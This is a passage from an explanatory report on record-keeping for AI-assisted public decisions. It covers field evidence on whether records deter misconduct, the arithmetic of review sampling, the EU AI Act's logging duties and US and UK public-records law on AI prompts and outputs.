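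A good rationale for the port case could be short, as long as the minister admitted what she hadn't checked:

> Before reading the briefing, I put the chance of contamination at 30%, because problems with this kind of cargo are rare. The briefing's estimate was 70%. I raised mine to 60%, mainly because of the inspection report, which I read in full. I have not confirmed with the inspectorate that the report is genuine. I compared the ship's last ports with the harbour master's list, and they matched. I did not open the other 11 documents. The strongest evidence against closing is that none of the crew is ill. I am closing the port anyway, because a few days of lost trade would do less harm than contaminated goods reaching the public. I considered holding only this ship, but some of its cargo is already on the dock. I will reopen the port if the laboratory finds the cargo clean, and reconsider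 today if the inspectorate can't confirm its report. I wrote this without AI.

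## Who reads the records, and whether unread records deter

The minister's rationale admits she hadn't confirmed the inspection report with the inspectorate. If a reviewer reads that sentence the same afternoon, he can call the inspectorate himself and expose the forgery. If nobody reads it until the shipping company complains, the port stays closed for two weeks. Even an unread record might help if knowing that somebody could read it makes the minister more careful. People in laboratory studies sometimes checked more when they expected to explain themselves, but they knew an experimenter would be listening. Two large field experiments, on police cameras and village roads, are more informative about records that few people read.

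### Cameras that few people watched

*A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, by Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, studied the introduction of body cameras in Washington, D.C. It randomly assigned 1,189 officers to wear a camera and 1,035 to go without, and compared the two groups over about seven months. Officers assigned cameras uploaded around 665 videos a year each, which suggests that most of them used the cameras.

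The cameras had no detectable effect on behaviour. According to *Evaluating the Effects of Police Body-Worn Cameras* (2017), an earlier working paper on the trial, officers without cameras used force 807 times a year per 1,000 officers. The estimate for officers with cameras was about 74 higher, but the data are consistent with anything from 95 fewer to 250 more. A fall of more than about 12% is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. Officers with cameras also received slightly more complaints, but neither difference was statistically significant.

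One plausible reason is that hardly anyone watched the footage, so officers had little reason to expect that anyone would see them break a rule unless someone complained. The Metropolitan Police Department's *Body-Worn Camera Program* (2015), the order in force when the trial began, required watch commanders to review recordings after an allegation of serious misconduct. The D.C. Police Complaints Board's *Leveraging Random Reviews and Body-Worn Camera Analytics to Enhance Police Training* reports that officers recorded 982,264 videos in the second half of 2021 and investigators used 10,615 of them, or 1.1%. By 2023 the order also barred officials from viewing footage routinely or at random solely to enforce policy.

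The trial can't confirm this explanation, because it didn't vary how much footage supervisors watched. Yokum and colleagues discuss several others. Officers with and without cameras attended about a third of calls together, so the cameras may have influenced both groups. Bystanders' phones may already have had whatever effect cameras can have, although the researchers also found no effect at night, when fewer people film. Officers report their own uses of force, and those with cameras may have reported a larger share of them, which would hide a real drop in force.

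The comparison with decision records is loose. An officer may use force within seconds, while the minister has time to think about who might read her file. On the other hand, the cameras beeped every two minutes to remind officers that the recording was on, and a machine log has no such reminder.

### Roads that auditors were certain to inspect

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) comes closer to testing whether readers matter. Olken studied 608 Indonesian villages about to build a road with a government grant. Every village had to account for its spending at open meetings, and each normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Olken randomly chose 283 villages to be told, before construction began, that they would definitely be audited. All the villages had to keep the same accounts, so the main difference was the chance that an expert would read those accounts.

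After construction, engineers dug samples from the roads to estimate how much material the villages had used. Olken compared the estimated cost, based on these samples and local prices and wages, with what each village claimed to have spent. About 27.7% of the money was missing in ordinary villages and 19.2% in those expecting an audit. If audits had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 17 experiments. Other analyses gave reductions of between 4.8 and 9.1 percentage points.

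The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than the auditors' corrections. Villages audited during construction did not differ significantly from those not audited until after the engineers had measured the road. A ministry that plans to review decisions should therefore announce the reviews in advance.

Almost a fifth of the money went missing even when an audit was certain. Auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly procedural faults, such as incomplete receipts, which couldn't prove theft. Officials facing audits also gave more project jobs to relatives, a practice the auditors didn't examine. Similarly, an adviser who knows that reviewers check which documents she opened may open all 12 without reading them.

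Deterrence probably also depends on consequences. The auditors presented their findings at public village meetings, and the audits had the largest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years.

Olken's result is good evidence that accounts deter more when an expert is certain to read them, but it concerns deliberate theft. An official who relies too heavily on AI often doesn't realise it. The threat of review can't make her weigh a risk she doesn't see, but it could still make her follow a checking routine.

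### What a 5% sample can catch

Few organisations can review everything. Suppose reviewers read a random 5% of records and spot 60% of the bad decisions among them:

```
chance of catching one bad decision      = 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03
chance of catching at least one of 50    = 1 - 0.97^50 ≈ 0.78
```

This can work in a benefits office. If a caseworker wrongly refuses 50 claims in a year because she follows a faulty AI recommendation, reviewers will probably catch at least one and can then check her other files. But on average they catch only 1.5 of the 50, so the remaining claimants depend on the office checking those files after it finds the first mistake.

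Sampling is nearly useless for a cabinet that makes five major choices a year. If one is bad, the chance of catching it is 3%, and if all five are bad, the chance of catching at least one is 14%. Reviewing every choice raises the chance of catching a particular bad one to 60%. Adding an equally skilled second reviewer raises it to 84%, provided the two don't tend to miss the same things.

The benefits figure is also too high if all 50 errors are of the same kind. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the reviewer always recognises this kind of error when she sees it and a 40% chance that she never does. The chance of catching at least one error then falls from 78% to 55%.

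A 3% chance is also a weak deterrent unless the penalty is large. Suppose proper checking takes a caseworker 20 minutes per claim, and one unchecked decision in ten turns out to be bad. Each skipped check then carries a 0.3% chance of exposure, so a selfish caseworker would keep skipping unless the penalty felt worse than about 111 hours of extra work. If reviewers look for missing checks in the document access logs and spot 90% of them, the chance of exposure rises to 4.5% and the penalty needed falls to about seven hours. Reviewers should therefore look for skipped checks as well as wrong answers.

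### Who could do the reading

The readers below could all use the port file, but they need different access and skills. An inspector general investigates a public body from outside its normal chain of command.

| Reader | Access and skill needed | Main weakness | If the reader relies on AI too |
|---|---|---|---|
| The minister, months later | Her own file and the outcome; willingness to admit error | She may defend what she did | The AI may suggest better reasons than she had |
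| Internal auditor | All records; sampling and log analysis | Works for the same ministry | May open only the files that software flags |
| Inspector general | Legal power over the ministry, and ideally its supplier; technical staff | Can investigate few cases | A mistaken summary may gain official authority |
| Court | Files relevant to one dispute; expert witnesses | Sees only cases that somebody brings | A summary may omit one side's best point |
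| Legislature | Overall figures and some secret files; specialist staff | Party loyalty | Members may ask only what the summary prompts |
| Automated screen | Records in a uniform format; people who can test the software | Misses problems it wasn't built to find | May share blind spots with the model that gave the advice |

An internal auditor is the best regular reader for most organisations. The D.C. Police Complaints Board cites the Police Executive Research Forum's recommendation that an internal audit unit review random footage, because review by an officer's own superiors may damage trust between them. The record of the port closure also needs a reader outside the ministry, since an internal auditor may hesitate to criticise the minister.

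People affected by a decision can read its record closely, but mainly the parts that concern them. Olken also had invitations to the accounting meetings distributed widely in some villages. Attendance rose by about 40%, and missing wages fell by 14 to 22 percentage points, but theft of materials didn't fall. Olken suggests that workers came to protect their own pay, whereas better materials would have benefited everyone a little. The shipping company will likewise study the port file closely, but if a decision costs a million people a dollar each, perhaps none of them will study its record that way.

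Software can screen every file. The Complaints Board reports that about 20 American police departments use software to analyse the audio from their body cameras. It also cites a study in Alameda, California, where uses of force fell by 36% after the police department adopted the software. The study is weak evidence because Truleo, the software's vendor, produced it, and the department introduced professionalism training at the same time.

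Screening every file can also increase the work for human reviewers. Suppose 500 of a benefits office's 10,000 decisions are bad, and the screening software flags 80% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. Reviewers then have 1,350 flagged files to read, of which only 400 are bad. The other 100 bad decisions are in unflagged files, which a reviewer who trusts the software will never open. Reviewers should therefore also read a random sample of unflagged files, and record their own verdict on each file before they see the software's.

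### What the records cost

Staff time costs far more than storage. If the port file contains 40 two-megabyte documents, storing it for ten years costs about 20 cents, assuming a price of two cents per gigabyte per month. If the minister spends 20 minutes on her rationale, an adviser two hours assembling the file, and a reviewer four hours reading it, their time costs about $380 at $60 an hour. That is trivial compared with the cost of closing a port.

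The same treatment would overwhelm the benefits office, because its 10,000 decisions would take more than 63,000 hours a year, or about 37 full-time jobs. If software fills in most of a short record and the caseworker spends a minute adding one line, the total is 167 hours. Reviewing 5% of the files for half an hour each adds 250 hours. Logging software costs extra, but even at the $24,000 a year that Thomasville pays for its program, that would be $2.40 per decision.

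Published costs from the two field experiments show why the type of record matters. Watching 5% of Washington's footage at normal speed would take about 12 full-time staff. Olken estimates that auditing a village costs $335, about 4% of the average project, and reduces theft by $468. He suggests that an audit rate of 25% or 50% might achieve most of the benefit for less money, but he didn't test either.

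### A tiered rule

A sensible rule would reserve the full record for decisions where a mistake does serious or lasting harm.

| Record | Decisions | Contents | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Hard to reverse, affecting many people, or threatening someone's liberty or home | Every field in the port file, including the first estimate and rationale | Every file, before the decision takes effect if time allows |
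| Short | Routine decisions about money, permits or services | Automatic log, model version, AI recommendation, final decision, and a line on what the official checked | Random sample, plus every complaint |
| None | AI only corrected spelling, changed the layout or arranged a meeting | Nothing beyond ordinary files | Occasional checks that the decision belongs here |

Someone other than the decision-maker should assign the tiers in advance, by type of decision. Otherwise officials will be tempted to classify a serious decision as routine, much as a police officer might relabel an incident to get an AI draft.

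A decision's importance may not be clear until long after it is made. Kingsland's $25 annual charge would have seemed to need only a short record at the time, although it applied to every registered device. For routine decisions, an office could therefore keep the complete machine log until the deadline for appeals has passed, then delete it. Washington's police similarly keep most footage for 90 days and extend that period for certain cases.

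### When review becomes box-ticking

Critics of record-keeping rules warn that officials will fill in forms that reviewers then approve without reading. Chicago's police had a similar problem with body-camera recordings. Lieutenants on every watch had to review one randomly chosen recording a day, but the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Public Safety Section Finds the Chicago Police Department Has Not Complied* reports that they did not complete all the required reviews in seven districts between November 2017 and March 2018. CBS News reported that some supervisors also chose shorter videos.

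CBS News reported that the police department responded by requiring lieutenants to log their reviews and districts to submit monthly reports. The department also planned a dashboard to show whether supervisors were doing the reviews. These measures make skipped reviews easier to spot, but a lieutenant could still log a video he barely watched. A follow-up by the Chicago Office of Inspector General found that the department had partially implemented some changes but still had no standard review process and no policy for identifying incidents that officers should have recorded but hadn't.

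Checking paperwork can still be useful, though. In Olken's villages, better scores on the auditors' administrative checklist were associated with less missing money, but the auditors' scores for the road itself were not. Sloppy records may therefore help an auditor choose where to look, at least until officials learn which checklist items matter.

Better review design can prevent some box-ticking. Software should choose the files, including some from every official, so that reviewers can't pick the short ones. Houston's police, for example, require supervisors to review two random videos per officer each month. Reviewers should also have to compare at least one claim in each file with its original source and write down what they found. To find missing records, an auditor can compare the list of decisions with the list of files, as Yokum and colleagues compared the number of videos with the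 number of calls to police.

An organisation can also test its reviewers by planting files with known errors, then withdrawing them before anyone acts on them. About 90 planted files would measure a 60% detection rate to within ten percentage points. If the true rate turned out to be 30%, the benefits office's chance of catching at least one of 50 bad decisions would be 53% instead of 78%. It would have to review 10% of its files to restore the 78% chance.

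## What the EU AI Act requires to be logged

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that treats AI much as product-safety law treats lifts and toys, will require some logs to be kept, but only for "high-risk" systems. Its logging rules give separate duties to the provider, which develops an AI system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. If the port were in the EU, the briefing tool's supplier would be the provider and the ministry would be the deployer.

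### Who has to log and who has to keep the logs

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people notice when a system may be becoming dangerous or has changed substantially, and help both the provider and the deployer monitor it in use. For most systems, Article 12 doesn't list specific fields, so the provider has to work out whether these purposes require logging the prompt, the retrieved documents or the model version.

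The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The log must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The list doesn't include inputs that produced no match, so an investigator may be unable to check later whether the system missed somebody.

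Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) sets the same rule for deployers (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 26*). Both duties cover only the logs under an organisation's own control. If the supplier runs the tool on its own servers and the ministry only uses it through a web page, the ministry may have almost no logs to keep. Article 21 lets authorities demand the provider's logs, but it doesn't let a person whose benefit claim failed do so. A deployer that wants its own copy of the logs should put that in the contract.

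Deployers must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. A benefits office that found its tool recommending wrongful refusals could therefore have to stop using it, and the office is much more likely to find the pattern if someone reads the logs.

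Organisations may not be ready for even these modest duties. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes Sharma's assessments of about a dozen organisations over a year. Most of the mid-sized companies had retention policies, but they often couldn't show that the policies covered their AI systems or that anyone knew how to retrieve the logs. Sharma is a consultant and the sample is small, but the finding is plausible because several American police departments couldn't even list their AI-assisted reports.

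### What Articles 12 and 26 leave out

Article 12 does not mention tamper evidence, so a vendor who tells the ministry that it requires hash chains or outside witnesses is wrong. An ordinary database that its administrators can edit could satisfy the wording. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance, and a careful provider might protect its logs for that reason. Hash chains and outside witnesses are still worth buying because they also guard against insiders like those in the Horizon case.

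Article 26 does not require deployers to record a human rationale. They must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it, and must tell individuals when they use a high-risk Annex III system to help make decisions about them. But a caseworker could read a recommendation, follow it and write nothing without breaching Article 26. Police who use biometric identification on recorded material must document every use in the relevant police file. This is the closest Article 26 comes to requiring a file on each decision, but the officer does not have to explain why the match seemed convincing. Other laws often require public bodies to give reasons for their decisions, whether or not they use AI.

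### When the duties start, and the penalties

As of October 2026, none of these logging duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III of the Act, which lists sensitive uses such as hiring and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to those in Annex I, which covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

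The Act will cover a system already in use on the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A benefits office that starts using a tool in November 2027 and leaves it unchanged could go more than two and a half years without compulsory logs. If it waits until January 2028, the duties apply from the first day, which unfortunately gives a hurried office a reason to buy early.

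The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 12, 14, 19, 26 or 86, but it added Article 26 to the subjects on which the European Commission must issue guidelines. Those guidelines could usefully explain how long an "appropriate" retention period is for, for example, a tool that assesses benefit claims.

Under Article 99, the maximum fine for breaching the logging duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies the lower figure applies, and the Omnibus extended this concession to somewhat larger firms, called small mid-caps. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million would risk at most €3 million. Each member state decides how far its public authorities can be fined, so in some countries a ministry that deletes its logs too early might not be fined.

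The Omnibus also put the AI Office, part of the Commission, in sole charge of policing most providers that build a system on their own general-purpose model. The office can order these providers to preserve data and documents. It could order a ministry to do so only if the ministry, or a body in the same undertaking, had also provided the system.

### Whether the port briefing counts as high-risk

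Critical infrastructure is one of the eight areas in Annex III, but the uses listed under it cover only digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, not ports. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the uses listed within each area as exhaustive. The port briefing is therefore probably not high-risk, and Articles 12, 19 and 26 wouldn't require anyone to log it.

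The answer would probably change if the ministry were worried about infection from the crew rather than contamination of the cargo. Annex III's migration section covers systems that public authorities use to assess the health risk posed by a person entering the country. That would include a tool that estimates whether each sailor is infectious, but not one that estimates whether the goods are contaminated. The Act makes this distinction because Annex III is mostly concerned with how AI affects individuals, so a decision with large consequences can fall outside it if no particular person is evaluated.

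A system on the list can still escape under Article 6(3), which the Commission calls a filter. The filter is for systems that don't materially influence a decision because they do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a human has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews it
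- perform a task that prepares for an assessment

The port tool isn't on the list, so it doesn't need the filter, but it would fail the test for preparatory tasks. The Commission's draft allows a preparatory tool to supply general information, such as the relevant legal provisions. A tool that produces a specific recommendation or an evaluation of the case plays too decisive a role, and 70% is an evaluation of this cargo. The draft also treats components whose joint output materially influences a decision as one system, so the supplier would have a weak case for exempting the retrieval software on the grounds that it only finds documents. The tool wouldn't be exempt because the minister makes the final choice, either. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) emphasises that putting a human in the loop is not enough for an exemption.

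Whether a judge's tool is high-risk can depend on small differences in what it does, as examples on the AI Act Service Desk's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* page show. A system that searches a database by keyword or general area of law is a search engine and isn't covered. A more advanced one that accepts questions in ordinary language and summarises published decisions passes the filter as a narrow procedural task. But a system that reads the facts of a case, picks the relevant precedents and suggests how they apply is high-risk. A judge could easily move from the second use to the third by pasting the facts of a case into the search box.

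Benefit decisions divide in a similar way, but the filter never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling here means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics, such as their health, finances or reliability. A tool that only sorted claims into piles could still be high-risk if it sorted them by how trustworthy each claimant seemed.

| System | On the Annex III list? | Does the filter exempt it? | Compulsory logs? |
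|---|---|---|---|
| Port briefing on a cargo | Probably not | Not relevant | No |
| Tool estimating whether each sailor is infectious | Yes | No | Yes |
| Keyword search for a judge | No | Not relevant | No |
| Ordinary-language search with case summaries | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tool that applies precedents to the facts of a case | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tool showing a caseworker the relevant benefit rules | Yes | Probably | No |
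| Tool recommending that the office refuse a claim | Yes | No | Yes |

These answers are provisional. The Commission took comments on its draft guidelines until 23 June 2026, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that there is no formal timetable for adopting them. Even the final guidelines won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

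The provider decides for itself whether the filter applies. It has to document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, so an investigator who finds no logs should ask for that documentation. If the provider was wrong to apply the filter, the missing logs may be a breach.

Data Protection Report points out that an organisation that uses a general-purpose chatbot for a high-risk purpose can itself become the provider. A court whose judges asked ChatGPT to extend the arguments in their judgments, as a labour judge in Colombia did, might therefore have to supply the logging as well as keep the logs. The Act would normally require the chatbot's original supplier to help, but not if the supplier has clearly specified, for example in its terms of use, that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The court could then have a duty to log without the technical means to do so.

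### What the draft standards would add

Because Article 12 is general, much of the detail will come from technical standards. Regulators presume that a system meets a requirement of the Act if its provider follows the matching harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU has published in its Official Journal for this purpose. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Only a standard on quality management is out so far.

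The logging standard, prEN 18229-1 (*AI trustworthiness framework*), is still a draft. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) sent it to its members for comment on 28 May 2026 and plans to publish it on 30 May 2027, about six months before the Annex III duties begin. That leaves providers little time to redesign a system, especially if this standard is delayed as the others have been.

The draft's definition of traceability is the best guide to what the logs are for. They should let an authority or the provider reconstruct how the system was functioning, in enough detail to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. If the Act covered the port tool, a log that met this definition could show that the approved version ran at 09:05 and was doing the kind of task it was sold for. It wouldn't need to show why the minister moved from 30% to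 60%, or that one of the 12 documents was forged, because a system can work as intended even when its input is forged.

The draft's examples of events, which include changes in sensor readings, computing load, prediction accuracy, security status and data quality, have the same emphasis. The definition also counts an expected change that does not occur as an event. This is more useful for decisions about people, because logs that record only what happened tend to hide errors of omission. For example, if a benefits tool that normally flags claims with missing evidence stops doing so, the log could record the missing flags.

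CEN's draft also goes further than the Act on retention. If a foreseeable harm is irreversible, the provider must ensure that logs last until people can identify the harm and attribute it. That could take years if a wrongful refusal leads to an eviction. The draft has a subsection on protecting logs, so providers may eventually have some duty to guard against alteration, though Article 12 doesn't mention one. A provider can ignore a harmonised standard, but it then has to prove compliance some other way.

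CEN's draft relies for some of its content on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). Voting on the standard closed on 10 February 2026, and a European standards project now lists it as a final draft. According to its abstract, it describes common logging capabilities and requirements and a supporting information model, which is a shared structure for recording events. A shared structure would help an inspector compare logs from many suppliers, but it can't show whether they logged the right things.

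### Awareness and explanation

Article 14 comes closer to the human side of the record. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must enable them to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name, and to disregard or override the output.

Awareness of automation bias is a weak remedy, though, since training people about it only partly helped in the cockpit research. A provider might also try to comply with just an on-screen warning. Article 14 doesn't require the overseer to record a first judgment or show what they checked, so an inspector would have trouble telling whether anyone had resisted the bias in a given case.

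Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that deployers base on the output of a high-risk Annex III system. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way they think harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. Critical infrastructure systems are excluded, so the shipping company couldn't use Article 86 even if Annex III did list ports under that heading.

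Article 26 does not require a caseworker to record a rationale, but a claimant may ask weeks later what part the software played in the decision. If the caseworker recorded nothing at the time, the deployer would have to reconstruct the answer from memory.

It is unclear when this right takes effect. The Omnibus postponed three sections of the Act's third chapter but not Article 86, so the article has formally applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those don't apply until December 2027. A claimant who used Article 86 before then would probably face a long argument about whether any system yet qualifies.

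Data protection law can already entitle people to an explanation of an automated decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her too risky. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, because she couldn't understand it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

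To give that kind of explanation truthfully, such as telling a claimant that the tool would have approved her with €200 more in monthly income, the office needs her original data and the exact model version, just as the port investigator needed them for his reruns. The court also held that a company that considers its method a trade secret must show the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. A national law can't automatically rule out access when a company claims a secret.

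The ruling concerned automated decisions, which may not include those where a person makes a real choice after reading an AI recommendation. Article 86 covers many of those cases, so it may matter more for decision records than anything in Article 12.

### Whether six months is long enough

Six months is longer than many deadlines for challenging an official decision. People usually have one month to object to an administrative decision in Germany, and two months to challenge one in court in France. Challenges to acts of the EU institutions must also be filed within about two months.

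Keeping logs for six months leaves no margin when appeals have stages. A French claimant can take two months to ask the authority to reconsider, wait two months for a reply, treat silence as a refusal, and then take another two months to go to court, six months after the original decision. The tool may have produced its recommendation weeks before that decision, so an office that deletes each entry at six months could lose the log before the claimant sues. If a German office doesn't explain how to object, the claimant generally has a year to do so, and the log could be gone for the second half of that year.

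Claims for compensation can come years later. The AI Office has five years to impose a fine under the Omnibus, so in 2032 it could still punish a breach whose logs were lawfully deleted in 2028. The Post Office's wrongful prosecutions took far longer than that to uncover.

Data protection law makes it hard to keep everything for a decade, because it allows organisations to keep personal data only for as long as their purpose requires. A benefits log is full of personal data, including health problems, debts, family details and how each caseworker works. Article 26(6) expressly makes its six-month minimum subject to data protection law, so a regulator could in principle insist on earlier deletion of some entries.

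Removing names from the logs helps only partly. A provider can monitor error rates from logs that nobody can connect to a person, but a claimant who asks why the office refused her, or a court, needs logs that can be linked to her.

The office can still sensibly delete a routine log once the appeal deadline has passed, but it would have to keep the log for at least six months and should allow a few extra weeks for late post. If someone appeals, the office would keep the relevant entries until the case ends. Both reasons for keeping entries are specific enough to defend to a data protection regulator, unlike the possibility that they will be useful one day. The office also has to make sure that its supplier follows the same schedule. Otherwise, the model version or the prompts could be lost while the office still holds the rest of the log.

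## When prompts and outputs count as public records

Even where the AI Act requires no log, older laws on public records may protect parts of the port file. These laws can impose three separate duties: to create a record, to keep it and to disclose it. A minister who writes down her reasons but shreds them a week later has met only the first duty, and one who locks them in an archive has met the first two. Freedom-of-information laws mostly cover disclosure, so they give an investigator little help if nobody created a record or if staff lawfully deleted it before he asked.

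### What American agencies have to keep

The Federal Records Act requires US federal agencies to make and preserve adequate documentation of their decisions. On 21 August 2026 the National Archives, which approves the schedules for destroying federal records, explained how the Act applies to AI. Its *Memorandum to Federal Agency Records Officers* (AC 11.2026) announced the advice, and its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* gave the details.

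Under this guidance, whether prompts and outputs are federal records depends on what the agency does with them. Using an AI platform does not in itself create a record. Prompts and outputs are more likely to count if officials relied on them in making a decision, circulated them to colleagues or captured them in an agency system. If a conversation stays on a company's platform, such as ChatGPT, the agency may not be considered to have received it.

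The National Archives uses two scenarios to show when prompts and outputs count as records. In one, an employee researching a white paper turns on an audit trail, which saves her questions and the AI's answers in case she needs them later. She then changes topic and never uses or shares them, so they are probably not records. In the other, an agency logs everything its staff do on its AI platform. When its security department suspects an employee of misusing resources, it captures his log and uses it in an investigation, and the log becomes a record.

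In the security scenario, a log kept inside an AI system isn't automatically a federal record, but it becomes one if someone captures it for an investigation. The agency may therefore have lawfully deleted the log before anyone has a reason to investigate the port closure.

Agencies can destroy federal records only under an approved schedule, but they can destroy two kinds quickly. Transitory records are those an agency needs for less than 180 days and doesn't need for legal or financial obligations. The agency can destroy them when they are no longer useful. Intermediary records are those staff use to create a later record, and staff can destroy them once the later record exists. For other records, the schedule depends on the kind of finished document, so an agency keeps an AI-written report as long as any other report of that kind.

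If the port were American, the minister headed a federal agency, and the investigator arrived two weeks after the closure, much of the port file could be gone under a permissive reading of the guidance.

| Part of the port file | Probable status | Could it lawfully be gone? |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser's request, saved in an agency system | Intermediary record | Yes, once the briefing exists |
| Raw draft, including the paragraph on uncertainty | Intermediary record | Yes, once the edited briefing exists |
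| Other answers that the adviser discarded | Not records, because nobody acted on them | Yes |
| Log of the 28 documents passed over | Not a record unless the agency captures and uses it | Yes |
| Minister's first estimate of 30% | Personal file if it is a private note, or a record if she files it as part of the decision | Yes, if it is a private note |
| Briefing that the minister read | Record, because she relied on it | Probably not |
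| Closure order and rationale | Records of the decision | No |

The investigator could therefore find a briefing and an order, but no sign that the adviser had cut a paragraph or asked the model five times and kept the most alarming answer.

But an agency that deleted this much would be taking a risk. The National Archives summarises the rule on intermediary records in one sentence, and the underlying schedule may be stricter about evidence of a decision. It also tells agencies that their policies must document how officials reach basic decisions and allow Congress to scrutinise them properly. The guidance doesn't cover e-discovery, the process of handing over electronic evidence in lawsuits, so other rules may forbid deletion once the shipping company threatens to sue. In the port case, the agency would have deleted the raw draft two weeks before that threat.

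A careful agency can avoid the problem by deciding that it needs the material, which the National Archives says it should then treat as a federal record. In one of the Archives' examples, an agency requires staff to keep the prompts they used to search for documents requested by a member of the public, in case they later have to prove in court how they searched. The agency could also require this for prompts behind any decision as serious as closing a port. But the guidance largely leaves that choice to each agency, including those that would prefer not to have the evidence.

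### Prompts under British law

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates freedom of information, first considers whether a public authority holds the information. According to the ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, the Freedom of Information Act covers both what staff generate with AI for work and their prompts. If the AI tool stores past conversations and someone requests them, the authority has to search the tool.

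A British adviser who asked the model five times would therefore find it harder to hide four of the answers. If they were still in the tool, a request could cover them even though nobody had acted on them. The ministry also couldn't withhold the 70% estimate just because it turned out to be wrong, though the ICO suggests that authorities explain any doubts about accuracy to the requester.

The ICO's guidance differs less from the American guidance than it appears to, because the ICO mainly discusses disclosure and the National Archives discusses what to keep. The ICO advises authorities to move official material from AI tools into their ordinary records systems and set suitable retention periods, but doesn't say how long those should be. If the ministry had deleted the conversations on schedule before anyone asked, it would have nothing to search. If it still had them, it could withhold exempt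 material or refuse a request that would cost too much to answer. Finding one morning's prompts about the port would probably be cheap, unlike finding every conversation in the ministry.

British freedom-of-information law can cover a minister's AI prompts. In March 2025, New Scientist used a request under that law to obtain ChatGPT conversations from Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. Those questions are fairly harmless, so the release doesn't show how a department would respond to a request for prompts about a disputed decision.

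### The American test for disclosure

Under the American Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), material counts as an agency record only if the agency created or obtained it and controls it when the request arrives. The National Law Review traces this test to a 1989 Supreme Court case, *Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts*. To judge control, courts consider whether the agency can use or dispose of the material, whether staff relied on it, and whether it became part of the agency's files.

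Because of the timing, disclosure depends on whether the agency kept the record. If the adviser's agency destroyed the raw draft as soon as the edited briefing existed, it no longer controlled that draft when the shipping company's request arrived. The company could not obtain the draft even if its legal argument was sound.

The closest precedent is *Cause of Action Institute v. Office of Management and Budget* (2021), in which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the browser histories on officials' computers were not agency records. The agencies had not used the histories, relied on them or put them in their records systems, and employees largely controlled whether to delete them.

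As the National Law Review points out, an AI conversation can differ from a browser history because an official may deliberately ask for analysis and then use it. The port adviser did that with the draft she passed on. But her discarded answers look much more like a browser history, since nobody relied on them and she may have been free to delete them. The precedent could therefore protect the part of the conversation that would best show whether she had picked the answer she wanted.

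A conversation may be subject to FOIA even if the official used a personal account. In 2016, the same appeals court rejected the argument that work emails automatically fall outside FOIA if an official keeps them in a private account. According to the National Law Review, similar reasoning could apply to a personal ChatGPT account if the official used it for agency business and the agency can retrieve the conversation.

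Requesters will find it harder to get material that only the supplier holds, such as a secret system prompt. Under *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), an agency generally doesn't have to obtain material that it never acquired. An agency with a contractual right to export the supplier's logs would find it harder to claim that it doesn't control them, but that right may not make the logs public records if the agency never used it.

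Even an agency record can be exempt from disclosure. In the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government's conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026), Steve Zansberg reports that the Department of Housing and Urban Development refused to release prompts and responses used in making its policies, citing an exemption that protects officials' deliberations before a decision. The browser-history case is only an analogy so far. Zansberg noted in September 2026 that no court had yet published a decision applying FOIA or a state records law to officials' conversations with chatbots.

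### Why the states disagree

Washington has gone furthest in releasing these conversations. Cascade PBS's *Everett officials, among others in WA, using ChatGPT for government work* (2025) draws on thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs, obtained after reporters from Cascade PBS and the radio station KNKX asked nearly a dozen cities for two years of records. Bellingham and Everett responded fastest and most fully, while Seattle was sending its records in instalments.

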